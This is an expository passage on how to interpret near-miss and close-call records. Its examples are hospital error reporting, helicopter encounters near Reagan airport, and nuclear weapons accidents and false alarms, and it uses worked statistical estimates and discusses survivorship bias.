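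The American College of Surgeons describes the result as more reported near misses, but the study measured what people said they would report in imagined cases. They may not file those reports when they are busy and the form is long. The survey also covered only one department, and it compared people who already differed in how safe they felt, so it can't show that making staff feel safer would lead to more reports. *Missing the near miss* (Kundu, Jung and Valle, 2021) also used imagined cases, about a patient with a pacemaker who was having radiation treatment.

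The possible effect on reporting makes a hospital's figures hard to interpret. Suppose a department receives 20 reports of near-losses one year and 40 the next. The table shows three explanations for the increase.

| | Near-losses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, more danger | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year, more candour | 200 | 20% | 40 |
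| Second year, less danger and much more candour | 100 | 40% | 40 |

A manager who assumes that more near-miss reports mean more danger might punish a department for reporting more honestly. Staff would then learn to report less, and safety would appear to improve. But if managers always welcome a rise in reports, they could miss a real increase in danger.

A lack of reports can be just as misleading. The Army's system contained no near-losses around Reagan airport, and pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. A safety officer in the helicopter's battalion told investigators, "Usually I've had a pretty easy job here." Yet radar showed that nearly half of the helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had gone above the height limit at least once. The Army did not routinely collect such data from its helicopters.

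Organisations can check reports against a count that does not depend on anyone's honesty, as the NTSB did with radar. A hospital could examine a random sample of treatment records each month. If the error rate in these samples stays steady while reports double, staff have probably become more candid.

Analysts can also estimate the total number of near misses by comparing two sets of reports. Suppose pilots report 30 close encounters and controllers report 20, of which six are the same. Controllers then reported a fifth of the pilots' encounters. If they also reported a fifth of all encounters, the total is about 100, although the two groups together reported only 44. The estimate will be too low if both groups mainly report the most frightening events, because their lists will then overlap more than they would by chance.

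An organisation can draw the wrong conclusion from honest reports. An automated system flagged 874 encounters around Reagan airport as possibly risky between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near mid-air collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years.

### Nuclear close calls

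Researchers have no series of nuclear wars from which to learn which warnings mattered, so their evidence consists almost entirely of near-losses. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) examine cases in which countries came close to using nuclear weapons and challenge the common view of the decades since 1945 as a time of successful restraint. Others see the same cases as evidence that safeguards work, since every crisis ended without a nuclear exchange.

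Accidents with single weapons raise the same question. In 1961, an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute and caught in a tree, and the other sank into almost 20 feet of mud. Drollette, an editor at the Bulletin, quotes the defence secretary Robert McNamara, who said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. In another accident, described by the NTI, a wrench fell 70 feet inside a missile silo and caused a fuel leak. The missile later exploded and threw its warhead 200 yards into a ditch, but the warhead did not detonate.

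The warhead's survival may show that it was well designed, but the accident also showed that a dropped tool could destroy a nuclear missile. As with the two seals, whether an observer should raise or lower her estimate of the danger depends on what she already knew about the warhead's design and the missile's vulnerability.

For years the US military counted no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. The journalist Eric Schlosser says the list contains mistakes and leaves out key events (*Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). None of the 32 caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried a 9% chance of one, the chance of no explosions would have been only about 5%, so the average risk was probably below 9%. But the risk could still have been much higher in a few accidents, perhaps including Goldsboro.

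Estimates of accidental nuclear war must also include the chance that someone responds to a false alarm or an accident by launching weapons. Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, counted ten incidents that could have led to a nuclear exchange. He estimated a 28% chance of another between 2022 and 2032 and a 5% chance that any one incident would escalate. Allowing for the possibility of several incidents, these figures imply about a 1.6% chance of an accidental exchange in the decade, which he rounded to 2%.

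The ten escapes do little to confirm that the chance of escalation is 5%. All ten would end peacefully 60% of the time if the chance were 5%, 90% of the time if it were 1%, and 11% of the time if it were 20%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high chance of escalation, but it is consistent with a wide range of lower ones.

Secret incidents make the record harder to use because their effect on the estimated risk depends on what the analyst assumes about escalation. Suppose there were 30 incidents in 80 years instead of ten. If she is sure that each had a 5% chance of escalating, her estimate of the yearly risk triples, from 0.6% to 1.9%. But if she started with no idea how likely escalation was, and gave every possible figure equal weight, the 20 extra incidents that didn't escalate also make her more confident in the safeguards, so her estimate rises only from 1.0% to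 1.2%.

People can agree on how many nuclear close calls there have been and still disagree about whether whatever stopped each one will be there next time. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His decision was a safeguard that worked if Soviet training reliably produced officers who would question such a warning, but it was luck if most of his colleagues would have reported an attack.

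Survivorship bias also weakens the argument from peaceful endings. If a nuclear war would have killed almost everyone who might now be counting close calls, the people counting will always find that none led to war, however dangerous the past was. The strength of this bias depends on how destructive the war would have been. It hardly affects the record of accidents with single bombs, because most of the world would have survived an explosion at Goldsboro and could have recorded it.
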